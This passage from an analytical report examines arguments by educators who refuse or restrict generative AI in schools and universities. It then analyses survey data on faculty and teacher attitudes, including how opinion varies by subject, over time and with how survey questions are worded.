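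This argument depends more on evidence about learning than the refusers' other main arguments do. If students who worked with a well-designed tutor later wrote and reasoned better on their own, the argument would fail for that tutor. Better general chatbots could strengthen it, because students can skip more effort when a machine can do more of an assignment.

A related argument, that AI output is unreliable, has lost force. The Dutch letter describes that output as accidentally true at best, which is no longer a fair account of the leading systems. In Radboud University's *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, Guest says that students taught through automation will be helpless when something breaks, "which will be often, based on the AI output we now see". Guest's worry about skill may still hold, since rare errors in fluent, mostly correct work are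 hard to notice without knowing the subject.

### Honesty and the meaning of grades

A student who hands in an essay claims to have written it. The university uses the teacher's grade to judge how well the student can do such work, and employers and the public rely on the degree for the same purpose. If a chatbot wrote the essay, the student's claim is false, and the grade and degree become weak evidence of the student's ability. Guest, van Rooij and their colleagues refuse to "rubber stamp degrees" that have no relation to university-level skills. They also write that it is not their role "either to police or promote cheating", a complaint that many teachers who use AI themselves would share.

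Better tools do not weaken this argument. If a chatbot writes a flawless essay, the student's claim to have written it is just as false and harder to disprove. But the argument is not enough to justify refusal, because students who disclose permitted use are not lying, and a supervised exam can show what they can do alone.

The comparison with essay mills, companies that sell students finished essays, has similar limits. It fits a student who has a chatbot write the whole paper, but it fits poorly when a student has one correct the grammar of a finished argument or asks it why the Weimar Republic had so many elections, which is closer to asking a tutor. A university that enforced the Dutch demand literally would treat all three as plagiarism.

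Dusseau and Reynoldson use "integrity" differently. In their fifth pledge, signatories refuse to make students or staff "violate the spirit of academic integrity by promoting the use of unethical products". The dishonesty is mainly by companies that trained models on other people's writing without permission, so students could not fix it by disclosing their AI use. This is the copyright objection in another form, so it succeeds or fails with that objection.

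### Agency

Dusseau and Reynoldson argue that education guides learners "to exercise their own agency in the world", and that generative AI in its current form is "corrosive" to that. Agency means acting on one's own judgement, and refusers fear that AI undermines it in two ways.

One argument for refusal is that a chatbot steers its users. A student who sees a fluent outline before forming a view tends to adopt the outline's view, and the class ends up writing similar essays. For younger students, the concern extends beyond essays. Elizabeth Bacon, a middle-school computer science teacher in California, told Langreo that "a machine emulating a person" is especially dangerous for children who are still learning empathy and how to get on with their peers. Rethinking Schools' *Human Beings! Human Beings!*, an open letter to teachers, likewise defends teaching as something human beings do with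 other human beings. Better tools would not remove Bacon's worry, because children may become more attached to a more convincing imitation of a person. How much chatbots steer students is an empirical question.

The other concern is consent. Companies add chatbots to software that universities already use, and students and staff find out afterwards. Van Rooij told Radboud University that AI often arrives in classrooms "without proper debate or consent". This objection applies even to an excellent tool.

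One objection is that a student who chooses to use AI also exercises agency, and a ban overrides that choice. *To Use or to Refuse* (2025), a study of engineering design education, takes a middle position. Students moved between different ways of working with AI within a single project, and some set it aside for tasks such as interviewing users, where they wanted human answers. The study calls this deliberate non-use "a sophisticated form of technological literacy", but students can only practise it if they are also allowed to use AI. Dusseau and Reynoldson promise to honour students' right to refuse AI but don't mention a right to use it, and the Dutch group would remove that right for assignments. Refusers could reply that schools routinely limit children's choices to protect their later independence. That argument works well for a ten-year-old but much less well for a university student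 of twenty-five.

### Labour, copyright and the environment

According to the July letter, generative AI involves "unacceptable legal, ethical and environmental harms", including the exploitation of workers and the piracy of art and writing. The Dutch group's reference list includes Time magazine's 2023 report that OpenAI used Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. The argument is that companies made these products by wronging people, that using or promoting the products supports those companies, and that teachers should not support them or lead students to do so.

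The first step holds for at least some of the companies, though courts are still deciding how far copyright law forbids training on published work. The second step is weaker for one person than for an institution. A teacher who has a chatbot write a quiz adds almost nothing to OpenAI's revenue, while California State pays the company $13 million a year under its contract. This may be why the second pledge concerns promoting institutional products. A teacher can still have a good reason to abstain privately. Some people won't use goods made by exploited workers, whether or not a boycott would work.

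The environmental claim is the weakest as written. Dusseau and Reynoldson blame generative AI for reversing "the global emissions reduction trajectory", but global emissions were still rising before ChatGPT. Refusers could defend the more modest claim that data centres need a lot of electricity and make emissions harder to cut.

Better tools would meet these objections only in part. A future model could be developed with licensed text and properly paid workers, and run on clean power, and the letter's phrases "in its current form" and "unethically-developed" leave room for accepting such a model. A model that was only more capable would not meet any of the objections. A university could keep student data away from the companies by downloading Meta's Llama and running it on its own computers, but this would not satisfy the signatories, because their pledge names Llama along with ChatGPT.

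### Who decides how to teach

Teachers constantly make small decisions that depend on knowing their students, such as which example to use or whether a class is ready to move on. Refusers argue that AI shifts these decisions to products whose makers have other interests, and that teachers who stop making the decisions themselves lose the ability to do so. Kane told Langreo that writing materials is how a teacher learns to think about what students need, and that relying on chatbots would "stunt my growth as a teacher". Bacon called much of the AI training offered to teachers "product marketing". The presenters at one session Williams attended spent "a few seconds" on the drawbacks.

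In a July 2025 report, the AAUP argues that managers, technology companies and the press present AI as new, opaque and enormously powerful, and that this strengthens companies and employers while closing off "critique, dissent, negotiation, and refusal". Guest and van Rooij warn that companies fund much academic research on AI, as tobacco firms once funded research that made cigarettes look safe. The comparison is a good reason to ask who paid for a study, but it doesn't show that AI is as harmful as tobacco, whose harms independent researchers established over decades.

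Commercial products such as textbooks already shape teaching, but a teacher can read a textbook before the class does, and its text stays the same all year. A chatbot can give students different answers, and its maker may replace the underlying model mid-term. This makes it harder for a teacher to take responsibility for what students learn from it.

The question of who decides would remain even if the tools were excellent, but the skill argument would be weaker. If AI came to write better lessons than most teachers, a teacher who refused it would protect their own craft but disadvantage their students somewhat. Refusers would then have to argue that students gain something from a teacher who has thought through the lesson. That seems plausible, but nobody can settle it by principle alone.

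### Restriction by age, subject and stage

Advocates of restriction use some of these arguments to propose rules with limits. *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), published by Fairplay, asks for a five-year pause on generative AI products that students use from preschool through high school. Fairplay is an American nonprofit that campaigns to protect children from technology companies. It reports in *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026) that 120 organisations and 142 experts signed. The signatories share most of the refusers' concerns, including threats to critical thinking, academic integrity, educators' role as professionals and the environment.

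But the demand fits only some of the concerns on that list. A data centre emits as much when an adult uses AI as when a child does, and its emissions will still be harmful in five years. A time limit and an age limit make sense if the main concern is children's development, because five years of research could teach something about it. Michael Mulgrew, the president of New York City's teachers' union, takes a similar position. In *No AI until high school*, Taitt reports that he called AI "a very dangerous thing" and said that schools should avoid new products until someone has properly vetted them. Educators who refuse AI because of how companies built it would not expect vetting to help.

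Restricting AI by subject or stage follows from the effort argument. Williams's example is the introductory programming course, where students learn by struggling. The same teacher could, without contradiction, allow AI in an advanced robotics project where the code is only a means to an end. An English department could bar chatbots from first-year writing and allow them for a final-year project on data. Others restrict the medium in which students work. *AI Nuisance*, an essay in the AAUP's magazine, quotes the Boston College English professor Carlo Rotella, who wrote in November 2025 that "doubling down on the humanity of the humanities" seemed to be working. One way of doing so that he describes is to require all work to be done with pencil and paper. People can support such a rule whatever they think of AI companies, even if they pay for a chatbot at home.

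### Three replies to refusers

*Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution*, by writing scholars at Writing Commons, argues that nearly all students and office workers already use generative AI, and that resistance is therefore "neither realistic nor sustainable". Students do get around bans on school equipment. In *Resisting GenAI in Education*, a parent writing as Emily (2025) reports that after the local district blocked ChatGPT on school devices, students there switched to Microsoft's Copilot. Emily still favours mass refusal.

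The objection does not apply to the July signatories, who promise to change what they do themselves and do not claim that students will follow. It is stronger against the Dutch demand for a ban. Guest and colleagues end their paper by saying that society could choose to give up these tools, just "like we have banned smoking from public spaces". Cognitive Bleed's *"Uncritical AI Adoption" vs. the Gain Equation* quotes this comparison before arguing that abstinence will fail. Smoking bans succeeded even though millions of people went on smoking at home. But those bans protected bystanders, and inspectors could see smoke in a restaurant, whereas a teacher can't see who wrote a take-home essay.

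Some students also support restriction. Guest told Radboud University that large numbers of students would favour banning ChatGPT and similar tools at universities. In *To Use or Not to Use*, Gao, Zhang and Chen (2026) surveyed 156 undergraduate and graduate students and found that 37 per cent supported generative AI use by neither students nor faculty, while 31 per cent supported use by both. The sample is small, and not supporting AI use is milder than wanting it banned, but the result suggests that some students in most classes will agree with a teacher who refuses AI.

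The second reply is that refusal hurts students who need the help most. The non-native English speaker who writes Replication Index uses AI to polish papers so that reviewers judge the ideas and not the fluency. An international student could say the same about essays, and a student with dyslexia may rely on software that now includes generative features. Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, reports that New York's moratorium lets students with disabilities and those learning English keep their assistive technology. The Dutch group's demand needs a similar exception but has none. The July pledges do not need one in the same way because they leave students free to use what they like. Still, a signatory who declines to use AI to translate class materials has to find another way to help a newcomer who reads little English.

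Some critics add that students whose teachers refuse AI will be unprepared for work. Leon Furze, an Australian education consultant who uses AI and teaches others to use it, answers in *The Right to Resist* that nobody has shown that a student whose literature or engineering teacher avoided AI will be worse off in five or ten years. This is a fair reply about a single course, but it would be less convincing if every teacher in a degree programme signed the letter. Furze also argues from the example of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who got rich without AI literacy classes. That proves nothing, since AI of this kind did not exist when they were at school.

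The third reply is that refusers are inconsistent because they condemn AI on laptops full of other companies' questionable products, or use it in private and keep it from students. Kane practises Spanish with a chatbot and finds AI handy for word problems. But Kane does not claim to refuse AI, and a teacher can reasonably use an answer key without giving it to the class. Declared refusers say they refuse "when and where we are able to do so", acknowledging that nobody can avoid AI completely. They are still abstaining, even if imperfectly, as is a vegetarian who wears leather shoes.

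Fernandes and McIntyre, in *Giving Voice to Generative AI Refusal in Rhetoric and Writing Studies*, neither police generative AI in their classes nor want to teach it. Not policing it avoids the damage that suspicion does to relations between teachers and students. But if the effort argument is right, students who quietly hand their essays to a chatbot lose as much in a class like theirs as in any other. Teachers who accept that argument have to design work that a chatbot can't do for the student, even if they never use one themselves.

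### The right to refuse

Furze did not sign the July letter but defends the people who did. Furze writes that the signatories are mostly saying they choose not to use AI themselves, not "you cannot use artificial intelligence in my class". Furze also thinks they have the facts on their side, partly because there is "no direct evidence" that generative AI improves learning. That claim is too strong, since some experiments with purpose-built tutors have found gains. But the defence does not depend on it, because a teacher might reasonably teach well without AI even if it helped the average student. Furze sees "perfectly good reasons" for some educators to use it and others to refuse. Unlike the July letter, the Dutch letter, which Furze mentions but sets aside, asks for a ban.

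The right to refuse is simplest where a teacher controls the whole course. It becomes difficult when a university requires AI competency for graduation, as Purdue does, and assigns the required course to someone who refuses to use AI. Academic freedom usually covers how a professor teaches, while departments decide what a programme must contain. Guy Curtis of the University of Western Australia proposes a test for students that also helps here. In *When students conscientiously object to using AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026), he suggests that before making AI compulsory, educators decide whether learning to use it is the goal or only a means to another goal. A student on a course in machine-assisted programming can't reasonably opt out of AI, but a marketing student planning a bakery's launch can write the plan unaided and meet the same goal. Likewise, a department has good grounds to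 insist that somebody teaches the programming course, but much weaker grounds to tell the marketing lecturer to use a chatbot.

Writing teachers in the United States have tried to put such options into professional guidance. According to AcademicJobs, a resolution of the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), the largest association of college writing teachers, defends faculty members' authority to choose their technologies and encourages them to offer AI-free assignments. *How NCTE Effectively Shut Down AI Resistance, Before Shutting Down CCCC* (Sano-Franchini, Adisa and colleagues, 2026) describes two further documents, a primer for students and academic integrity guidelines for teachers, which both stressed that students and teachers could opt out. The eleven-member committee that wrote them had mixed views on AI. Its members say that the parent body, the National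 Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), delayed and obstructed the documents for almost a year before it dissolved CCCC in July 2026. The council's leaders cite finances, falling participation and governance problems. The committee members suspect other motives but do not show that AI was one.

In an abstract for a 2027 conference of the American Association for Applied Linguistics (AAAL), Sano-Franchini, Fernandes and McIntyre write that they have found the word "refusal" itself provokes reactions from relief to "outright hostility". Reynoldson, the July letter's co-author, explains such reactions in *Respecting Autonomy, Rejecting Inevitability*, an episode of the podcast explAInED. Reynoldson and the hosts discuss how people can mistake a personal choice for a moral judgement of those who choose otherwise, and say there should be room for careful use as well as resistance. The mistake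 is understandable in colleagues who read the letter, because it describes the products they use as unethical and the harms as unacceptable. A teacher who planned a lesson with ChatGPT will probably feel accused, whatever the signatories intended.

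## What surveys show about where educators agree and where they split

Surveys include educators who would not sign an open letter, such as a lecturer who allows chatbots in one course and bans them in another. In surveys since mid-2025, large majorities of educators have said AI harms students' critical thinking. Educators disagree about whether AI is bad for education on balance, how much it helps, and whether to teach with it.

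### Who answered

The most trustworthy sample is of school teachers. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), conducted for the American public broadcaster NPR, polled 545 American teachers of preschool to 12th grade between April 27 and May 5, 2026. Ipsos drew them from a panel that it recruits at random, so nobody could join by following a link. The margin of error is 5 percentage points, which is small enough for overall results but too large for comparing, say, maths teachers with English teachers.

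Surveys of university faculty have weaker samples. Angehr and colleagues analysed 3,482 responses that the College Board, the nonprofit behind the SAT admissions test, collected between June and August 2025. They do not explain how the College Board recruited respondents or how many people did not respond to the invitation. About one in eight respondents gave their main role as administrator, admissions officer or "other", so not everyone in the sample teaches.

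*The AI Challenge*, by Watson and Rainie, reports on a survey of 1,057 American faculty conducted between October 29 and November 26, 2025. The American Association of Colleges and Universities (AAC&U) ran the survey with Elon University and invited faculty already known to it. Watson and Rainie call the survey "non-scientific" and its results "not generalizable".

The University of British Columbia (UBC) in Canada surveyed its faculty between February 17 and March 9, 2026, and received 491 complete responses. UBC describes the respondents as representative of its teachers, but outsiders cannot check that without knowing how many people it invited.

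The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, surveys the university's Faculty of Arts and Sciences every year. More than 460 professors answered in 2026, according to *2 in 3 Harvard Professors Say AI Has Negative Impact* (Whitford, 2026). In 2025, the Crimson emailed an anonymous survey link to 1,425 people. If the 2026 mailing list was about as long, roughly a third replied, which is high for an emailed survey.

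The news site Inside Higher Ed got a far lower response rate. With the firm Hanover Research, it emailed 100,296 faculty members between September 21 and October 8, 2026, and 1,665 replied, or about 1.7 per cent. Whitford (2026), in *Ahead of Midterms, Faculty Report Self-Censoring on DEI, Politics*, gives a margin of error of 2.4 points and reports that AI has eroded professors' confidence that students' work is their own and damaged trust.

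That margin covers only random sampling error. Suppose exactly half of the 100,296 think AI has damaged trust, and that people who think so are twice as likely to reply, at 2.2 per cent against 1.1 per cent. About 1,100 of them would answer, along with about 550 of the others. Two-thirds of respondents would then say AI has damaged trust, although only half of the full group thinks so, and the stated margin of error would still be 2.4 points. The actual bias on AI questions is probably smaller, because the survey was mainly about politics and working conditions, and few people would have opened it because of their views on AI.

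The Digital Education Council, an alliance of universities and companies, surveyed people in many more countries. Its 2026 survey gathered 45,398 responses from students and faculty in 35 countries, according to the trade site Solutions Review. The sample's size doesn't make it representative, but the survey is useful for comparing regions because the council ran it in all of them.

### Near-agreement that AI weakens critical thinking

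In the College Board survey, 85 per cent of respondents agreed that AI tools make students "less likely to develop critical thinking abilities". In the AAC&U survey a few months later, 90 per cent expected AI to diminish students' critical thinking, and 66 per cent expected it to do so a lot. In UBC's *Faculty Perceptions of Generative AI*, 90 per cent were concerned that AI may be degrading those skills.

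School teachers who gave a judgement were about as likely as faculty to worry that AI makes critical thinking harder to learn. Ipsos asked teachers how well the statement "AI makes it harder for students to learn critical thinking skills" described their views. In response, 54 per cent answered "extremely well" or "very well", 18 per cent answered "somewhat well", and 16 per cent said they had too little experience with AI to judge. Among those who did give a judgement, 87 per cent (72 of every 83) thought the statement fitted their views at least somewhat well.

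All these questions make it fairly easy to express worry. The College Board offered four answers, from "completely agree" to "completely disagree", with no neutral option or "don't know", so people without an opinion had to pick a side or skip the question. UBC asked about concern over what "may" be happening, which is easier to express than a firm prediction. AAC&U asked how much AI would diminish critical thinking, so a professor who believed that AI strengthens it could only answer "not at all", the same answer as colleagues who expected no effect.

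Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. That tendency cannot explain much of the 85 per cent, though, because the same respondents agreed far less often with favourable statements about AI. For example, only 33 per cent agreed that it helps students develop better research skills.

Educators share other worries almost as widely. In the College Board survey, 89 per cent agreed that AI makes students overly dependent on technology for basic tasks, and 84 per cent agreed that it reduces their ability to express original ideas. In the AAC&U survey, 83 per cent expected it to shorten students' attention spans. As many educators worry about cheating as about students' thinking.

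These beliefs don't prove that AI causes harm. Teachers see a great deal of student work, so their impressions are some evidence, especially when people in very different jobs share them. But a history teacher whose class writes worse essays than in 2021 cannot know how the same students would have written without chatbots, or without the pandemic. Someone who expects AI to do damage will also find apparent examples in any set of essays.

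### Division over benefits, balance and teaching with AI

Educators disagree about AI overall. When the College Board asked respondents for their "overall sentiment" about AI in higher education, 45 per cent were negative, 22 per cent neutral and 34 per cent positive. Since only about 15 per cent had rejected the statement about critical thinking, more than half of the favourable group must think that AI weakens it. They seem to believe that the damage is worth accepting, or that good teaching can reduce it.

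Opinion is also split on whether AI helps students. In the College Board survey, 47 per cent agreed that it lets students learn at their own pace, and 44 per cent agreed that its feedback makes students better writers. In Watson and Rainie's survey, about 61 per cent expected AI to enhance and customise learning, but only 41 per cent expected it to improve research skills and 27 per cent expected it to increase creativity.

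School teachers are more pessimistic. In the Ipsos poll, 61 per cent said that the statement "AI helps students who are behind catch up with their peers" described their views not too well or not at all, and only 3 per cent said it described them very or extremely well. Advocates of AI tutoring, by contrast, expect it to help most where students have the least support. Only 21 per cent of the teachers said that their school provides AI software for students, so their experience is mostly of general chatbots on pupils' own devices. They might rate a purpose-built tutor more highly.

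Teachers see more benefit in their own work. Brenan (2026), in the Gallup report *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, found that 59 per cent of American school educators had used AI tools in the past year. Of those users, 64 per cent, or about 38 per cent of all educators, said AI freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. This gives some support to the advocates' claim that teachers spend the time they save on better things, but it relies on teachers' own reports. Ipsos found that 69 per cent of users felt more productive, but among all teachers 32 per cent agreed that AI was making them better at teaching and 52 per cent disagreed.

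In UBC's survey, faculty were more divided over whether to teach with AI than over any other question. Fifty-eight per cent agreed that building generative AI into courses is important for students' future careers, and 28 per cent disagreed. Faculty agreement varied widely between subjects. Only 36 per cent of students agreed with the statement.

Teaching *about* AI is much less controversial. In the Ipsos poll, 78 per cent of school teachers thought that responsible use should be part of the curriculum. Only 13 per cent had redesigned assignments so that students may or should use AI, while 39 per cent required more work by hand. These positions are compatible, since a teacher can want students to learn how chatbots go wrong and still have them write essays by hand. The 78 per cent figure is therefore not evidence of support for bringing AI into every subject.

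Faculty are less sure that students need such teaching. In the AAC&U survey, 49 per cent called it extremely or very important for students to develop AI literacy before they graduate, and 24 per cent called it only slightly important or irrelevant to their success. Faculty also disagree about particular uses of AI. Fifty-two per cent said that following a detailed AI outline is cheating, 29 per cent called it legitimate, and most of the rest were unsure.

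Press releases have tended to lead with the agreement. College Board (2026) announced "near-universal concern" about writing and critical thinking, although its own researchers describe overall sentiment as "somewhat mixed". The headline of Elon University's *Elon/AAC&U national survey* (2026) was that 95 per cent of faculty fear student overreliance on AI. UBC instead described "a faculty body deeply divided", and *Teachers Debate AI in Classrooms* (Solis, 2026) likewise reports a divide among educators who answered an Education Week survey. These reports can all be accurate because some headlines draw on questions about harm and others on questions about AI's place in teaching.

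These surveys don't show whether educators who disagree about AI dislike each other. Neither the College Board nor Ipsos asked respondents what they think of colleagues on the other side. The closest evidence is from AAC&U, where 82 per cent of respondents named faculty resistance as a challenge to adopting AI in their department's courses. But respondents could give that answer about colleagues they like, and those who refuse to use AI might be proud of the resistance.

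### How much bias the results could survive

Without random samples, nobody can say exactly what share of all faculty hold a given view, but some findings are much more robust to sampling bias than others. If only half of American faculty believed that AI weakens critical thinking, believers would have to be nearly six times as likely as everyone else to answer a survey for 85 per cent of its respondents to say so (85 divided by 15 is about 5.7). A difference that large is hard to believe across three faculty surveys with different organisers, especially when a random sample of school teachers gives a similar result.

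The overall balance of opinion is much less certain. In the College Board survey, 45 per cent of respondents were negative about AI and 34 per cent were positive, a ratio of about 1.3 to one. If people who dislike AI were a third more likely to respond, the two groups could be equal in size in the profession as a whole. If enthusiasts were more likely to respond, the true balance would be more negative than the survey suggests. The survey therefore supports the claim that both camps are large but does not establish which is larger.

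Self-selection matters even more for measuring polarisation. People with strong feelings about AI, for or against, are more likely to answer a survey about it than people who don't much care, so the sample will have too few people in the middle even if nobody intended any bias.

### Measuring the spread

If negative answers count as −1, middle answers as 0 and positive answers as +1, the variance of the scores shows how far opinion gathers at two ends. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. It is quicker to calculate as the average of the squared scores minus the square of the mean.

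If half of the respondents are negative and half positive, the mean is 0 and every squared score is 1, so the variance is 1. This is the highest possible value and matches polarisation in the strict sense. If a third choose each answer, the mean is still 0, but a third of the squared scores are 0, so the variance is 0.67. If everyone gives the same answer, the variance is 0.

In the College Board survey, scoring the 34% on one side as 1, the 45% on the other as −1 and everyone else as 0 gives a mean of −0.11. The variance is about 0.78, or 0.77 after correcting for published percentages that add up to 101. Equal thirds would give 0.67 and an even split between the two sides would give 1, so opinion leans somewhat towards the ends, but the profession is far from divided into two camps.

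UBC asked its faculty whether they saw AI's impact on higher education as more of an opportunity or a challenge. Forty per cent said a challenge, 7 per cent an opportunity and 53 per cent both. If an opportunity is scored as 1, both as 0 and a challenge as −1, the mean is −0.33 and the variance is 0.36, less than half of the College Board's.

The variance should be read with the mean. At UBC, the variance of 0.36 reflects many respondents in the middle and hardly any at the favourable end. If 90 per cent of a group agreed with a statement and 10 per cent disagreed, the variance would also be 0.36, but the mean would be 0.8 and the low variance would reflect near-unanimity.

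Using only three scores also hides how strongly people feel, because "somewhat negative" and "very negative" both count as −1. UBC published all five answers to its question about careers: 17 per cent strongly disagreed, 11 per cent somewhat disagreed, 14 per cent chose neither, 26 per cent somewhat agreed and 32 per cent strongly agreed. On a scale from −2 to +2, an even split between the two extremes would have a variance of 4, and an even spread across all five answers would have a variance of 2. The UBC answers have a variance of about 2.1, and almost half of the respondents chose one of the two strongest answers. Among the survey questions here, educators come closest to being polarised on this one.

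The same method gives only about 0.9 for the Ipsos question on whether AI has a positive or negative impact on school education. Strong critics far outnumbered strong enthusiasts among teachers, with 20 per cent calling the impact very negative and 2 per cent calling it very positive.

### What happens when respondents can answer "both"

UBC's faculty may be no less divided than the Americans in the College Board survey. The two surveys offered different middle answers. Someone who thinks AI is excellent for explaining statistics but terrible for first-year essays would answer "both" at UBC. The College Board's middle answer was "neutral", which hardly describes that view, so the same person would probably weigh the two and choose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative".

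The same set of opinions could have produced both the College Board's results and UBC's. Of every 101 College Board respondents, 45 were negative, 22 neutral and 34 positive. If 5 of the negative respondents and 27 of the positive ones had answered "both" when given the chance, the result would have been 40 negative, 54 neutral or "both", and 7 positive, almost exactly UBC's. Most of the change would have to come from the positive group, which is plausible because more than half of that group already agreed that AI weakens critical thinking.

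The other surveys fit this explanation. The more easily a mixed opinion fits the middle answer, the more people choose that answer and the smaller the variance:

| Survey and question | Middle answer | Negative | Middle | Positive | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angehr and colleagues: AI in higher education overall | "Neutral" | 45% | 22% | 34% | 0.77 |
| Watson and Rainie: effect on students' careers | "Equally positive and negative" | 49% | 20% | 20% | 0.67 |
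| Watson and Rainie: colleges' role in society | AI will enhance some aspects and diminish others | 39% | 48% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Ipsos: impact on school education | "Mix of positive and negative impact" | 40% | 49% | 9% | 0.40 |
| UBC: opportunity or challenge | "Both" | 40% | 53% | 7% | 0.36 |

For the question on careers, the variance leaves out the 11 per cent who answered "don't know".

The two AAC&U questions are the most informative comparison because the same people answered both. Only 20 per cent thought that AI's effect on students' careers would be "equally" good and bad. A professor who expects eight parts harm to two parts benefit would have to choose "more negative than positive" instead. On the role of colleges in society, 48 per cent chose the middle answer, that AI would enhance some aspects and diminish others, which the same professor could also choose. The Imagining the Digital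 Future Center (2026), the research centre at Elon University that ran the survey with AAC&U, published the question wording.

The questions also differ in topic, and people may have more mixed feelings about society than about jobs. To separate the effect of the topic from that of the middle answer, researchers would have to ask random halves of one sample the same question with different middle answers.

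The answer "both" has its own drawback, because it hides which way people lean. At UBC, 90 per cent of respondents were worried about critical thinking, so at least 43 of the 53 per cent who answered "both" must share that worry. Some of them may be critics who grant that AI is good for proofreading. A follow-up question asking people who answer "both" which side weighs more would show which way they lean and still count them as a separate group. UBC's forced choice between the words "opportunity" and "challenge" is also odd, since a teacher may enjoy a challenge.

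### Change over time

Harvard has the clearest trend. Among professors who answered the Crimson's survey, the share who said that AI had affected their courses negatively rose from 42 per cent in 2025 to nearly two-thirds in 2026. If about as many people answered in both years, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 7 points, and this one is over 20. But the Crimson doesn't track the same individuals each year, so part of the change may come from different people deciding to answer.

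The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026) analysed about 4,300 syllabi and found that professors increasingly restrict AI and devices in class. This evidence doesn't depend on who fills in a questionnaire, so it makes it more likely that the souring in the survey is real, at least at Harvard.

The Crimson first asked faculty about AI in 2023, but its question then was about the future of higher education, while its 2025 question was about the professor's own courses. *Nearly Half of Surveyed Faculty Pessimistic on AI Impact in Higher Ed*, by Hamid and Schisgall, reports that 47 per cent of faculty in 2023 expected AI to have a negative impact and 21 per cent a positive one. The negative share fell to 42 per cent in 2025 before rising to about 65 per cent. The apparent warming between 2023 and 2025 may come entirely from the change in wording, since a physicist whose students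 sit supervised exams might worry about AI's effect on higher education but see no problem in their own courses.

Many professors who were guessing about AI's effects in 2023 can now judge them from their own classes. In 2023, more than half of the Harvard respondents said they had never received work made with AI. By spring 2025, nearly 80 per cent had received work they knew or believed was AI-made, as The Harvard Crimson reported, and in 2026 nearly nine in ten had.

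Evidence from elsewhere is thinner, but in North America it mostly points the same way. In the Digital Education Council's surveys, the share of faculty in the United States and Canada who intend to use AI in teaching fell from 76 to 67 per cent within a year, while it stayed roughly stable in Asia, Europe and Latin America. The contrast suggests that changes in the tools are not the main cause, since faculty everywhere can use much the same ones. About two-thirds of faculty in the United States and Canada still intend to use AI, though that doesn't mean they approve of it.

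Educators' use of generative AI rose quickly and then, at least in schools, levelled off. Angehr and colleagues cite surveys by the consultancy Tyton Partners, in which daily or weekly use among American college faculty grew from 4 per cent in spring 2023 to 30 per cent in spring 2025. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports findings by Education Week's research centre that use among school educators held steady over the year to November 2026. The NPR polls of teachers don't show how opinions of AI changed over time, because the comparisons Ipsos published with its 2023 poll cover topics such as job satisfaction and working conditions, but not AI.

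Opinion can become more negative without becoming more polarised. With negative views scored as −1, neutral as 0 and positive as 1, a faculty that is 65 per cent negative has a variance of 0.91 if everyone else is positive, but 0.23 if everyone else is neutral. If most of the remaining third at Harvard are undecided, professors there are converging on a low opinion of AI in their courses.

Harvard professors' classroom rules are a better test of how far they are split, because the Crimson reported figures for both extremes. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who ban AI completely rose from 20 per cent to about 25, while the share who permit it without limits fell from 8 per cent to 4, so the two groups together stayed at just under 30 per cent. The share without any policy fell from 10 per cent to 3.5, and the share who allow AI for some purposes but not others grew from about 62 per cent to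 67. Harvard professors have become more critical of AI and stricter about it, but most still allow it under some conditions.

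## Statistical studies of who welcomes AI and who resists it

A professor's subject is one of the best available predictors of their opinion of AI, but a weak one. In the College Board survey, 66 per cent of English faculty were negative about AI in higher education, against 25 per cent in business and communications. The figure was 58 per cent in history and the humanities, 41 in the natural sciences, 34 in mathematics, and 30 or below in each of engineering, computer science and health sciences. Angehr and colleagues note much the same pattern among high-school teachers.

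Even in English, 17 per cent were positive. Based on the published percentages, if one English professor and one business professor were picked at random, the business professor would be more favourable about 58 times in 100 and the English professor 12 times. In the rest, both would be negative, both neutral or both positive.

Scored from −1 to 1 as before, the College Board answers had a variance of 0.77. Differences between the averages of the twelve named fields account for roughly 0.065 of that, or 8 to 9 per cent. The figure is approximate because respondents could name more than one field. The rest, about nine-tenths, is disagreement among people who teach the same subject.

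Whether professors use AI themselves accounts for about as much of the difference in attitudes. Among those who had never used it in their work, 69 per cent were negative about it and 10 per cent positive. Users were almost evenly split, with 38 per cent negative and 40 per cent positive.

The type of college matters far less. The share of faculty who were negative rose from 36 per cent at open-enrolment colleges to 51 per cent at the most selective, but on the same scoring selectivity accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance. Angehr and colleagues also compared two-year with four-year colleges, regions, and newer with longer-serving faculty, and found few significant differences.

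Other surveys find similar gaps between subjects. In Watson and Rainie's survey, 40 per cent of arts and humanities faculty never used generative AI, compared with 28 per cent in the social sciences and 26 per cent overall. Arts and humanities faculty made up 37 per cent of the sample, according to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, so the rate outside the arts and humanities must have been about 18 per cent. At UBC, 61 per cent of faculty in education, the humanities and the social sciences had not used AI for teaching, compared with 20 per cent in law and business.

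The widest gap between fields concerns careers. At UBC, 85 per cent of faculty in medicine and health and 80 per cent in science and engineering agreed that building AI into courses matters for students' careers, compared with 26 per cent in education, the humanities and the social sciences. Field accounts for about a quarter of the variation in whether people agreed, three times its share in the College Board's question about overall sentiment. UBC's faculty came closest to being polarised on this question, and much of the division was between fields.

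### Take-home writing as an explanation

Angehr and colleagues think the differences between subjects come largely from how each one assesses students. A history course may base most of its grade on take-home essays, which a chatbot can write, while a calculus course can rely on supervised exams.

Their figures fit this account. Sixty per cent of English faculty reported regular or frequent incidents with students' AI use that needed intervention, compared with 27 per cent of mathematics faculty. Seventy per cent of English faculty had a formal classroom policy on AI, compared with 34 per cent in mathematics.

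Mathematics is the most useful comparison because its students use AI for homework too. Mathematics professors were 58 percentage points more likely than English professors to say that students use AI to solve homework problems, yet only about half as likely to be negative about it. This suggests that students' use of AI is not enough by itself to turn faculty against it. A plausible reason mathematicians are less negative is that homework was never their main evidence of what a student can do.

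The survey did not ask respondents how they assess their own students, so the explanation relies on what is typical of each field. A direct test would compare historians who assign take-home essays with historians who set exams. If the explanation is right, those who assign essays should be clearly more negative about AI.

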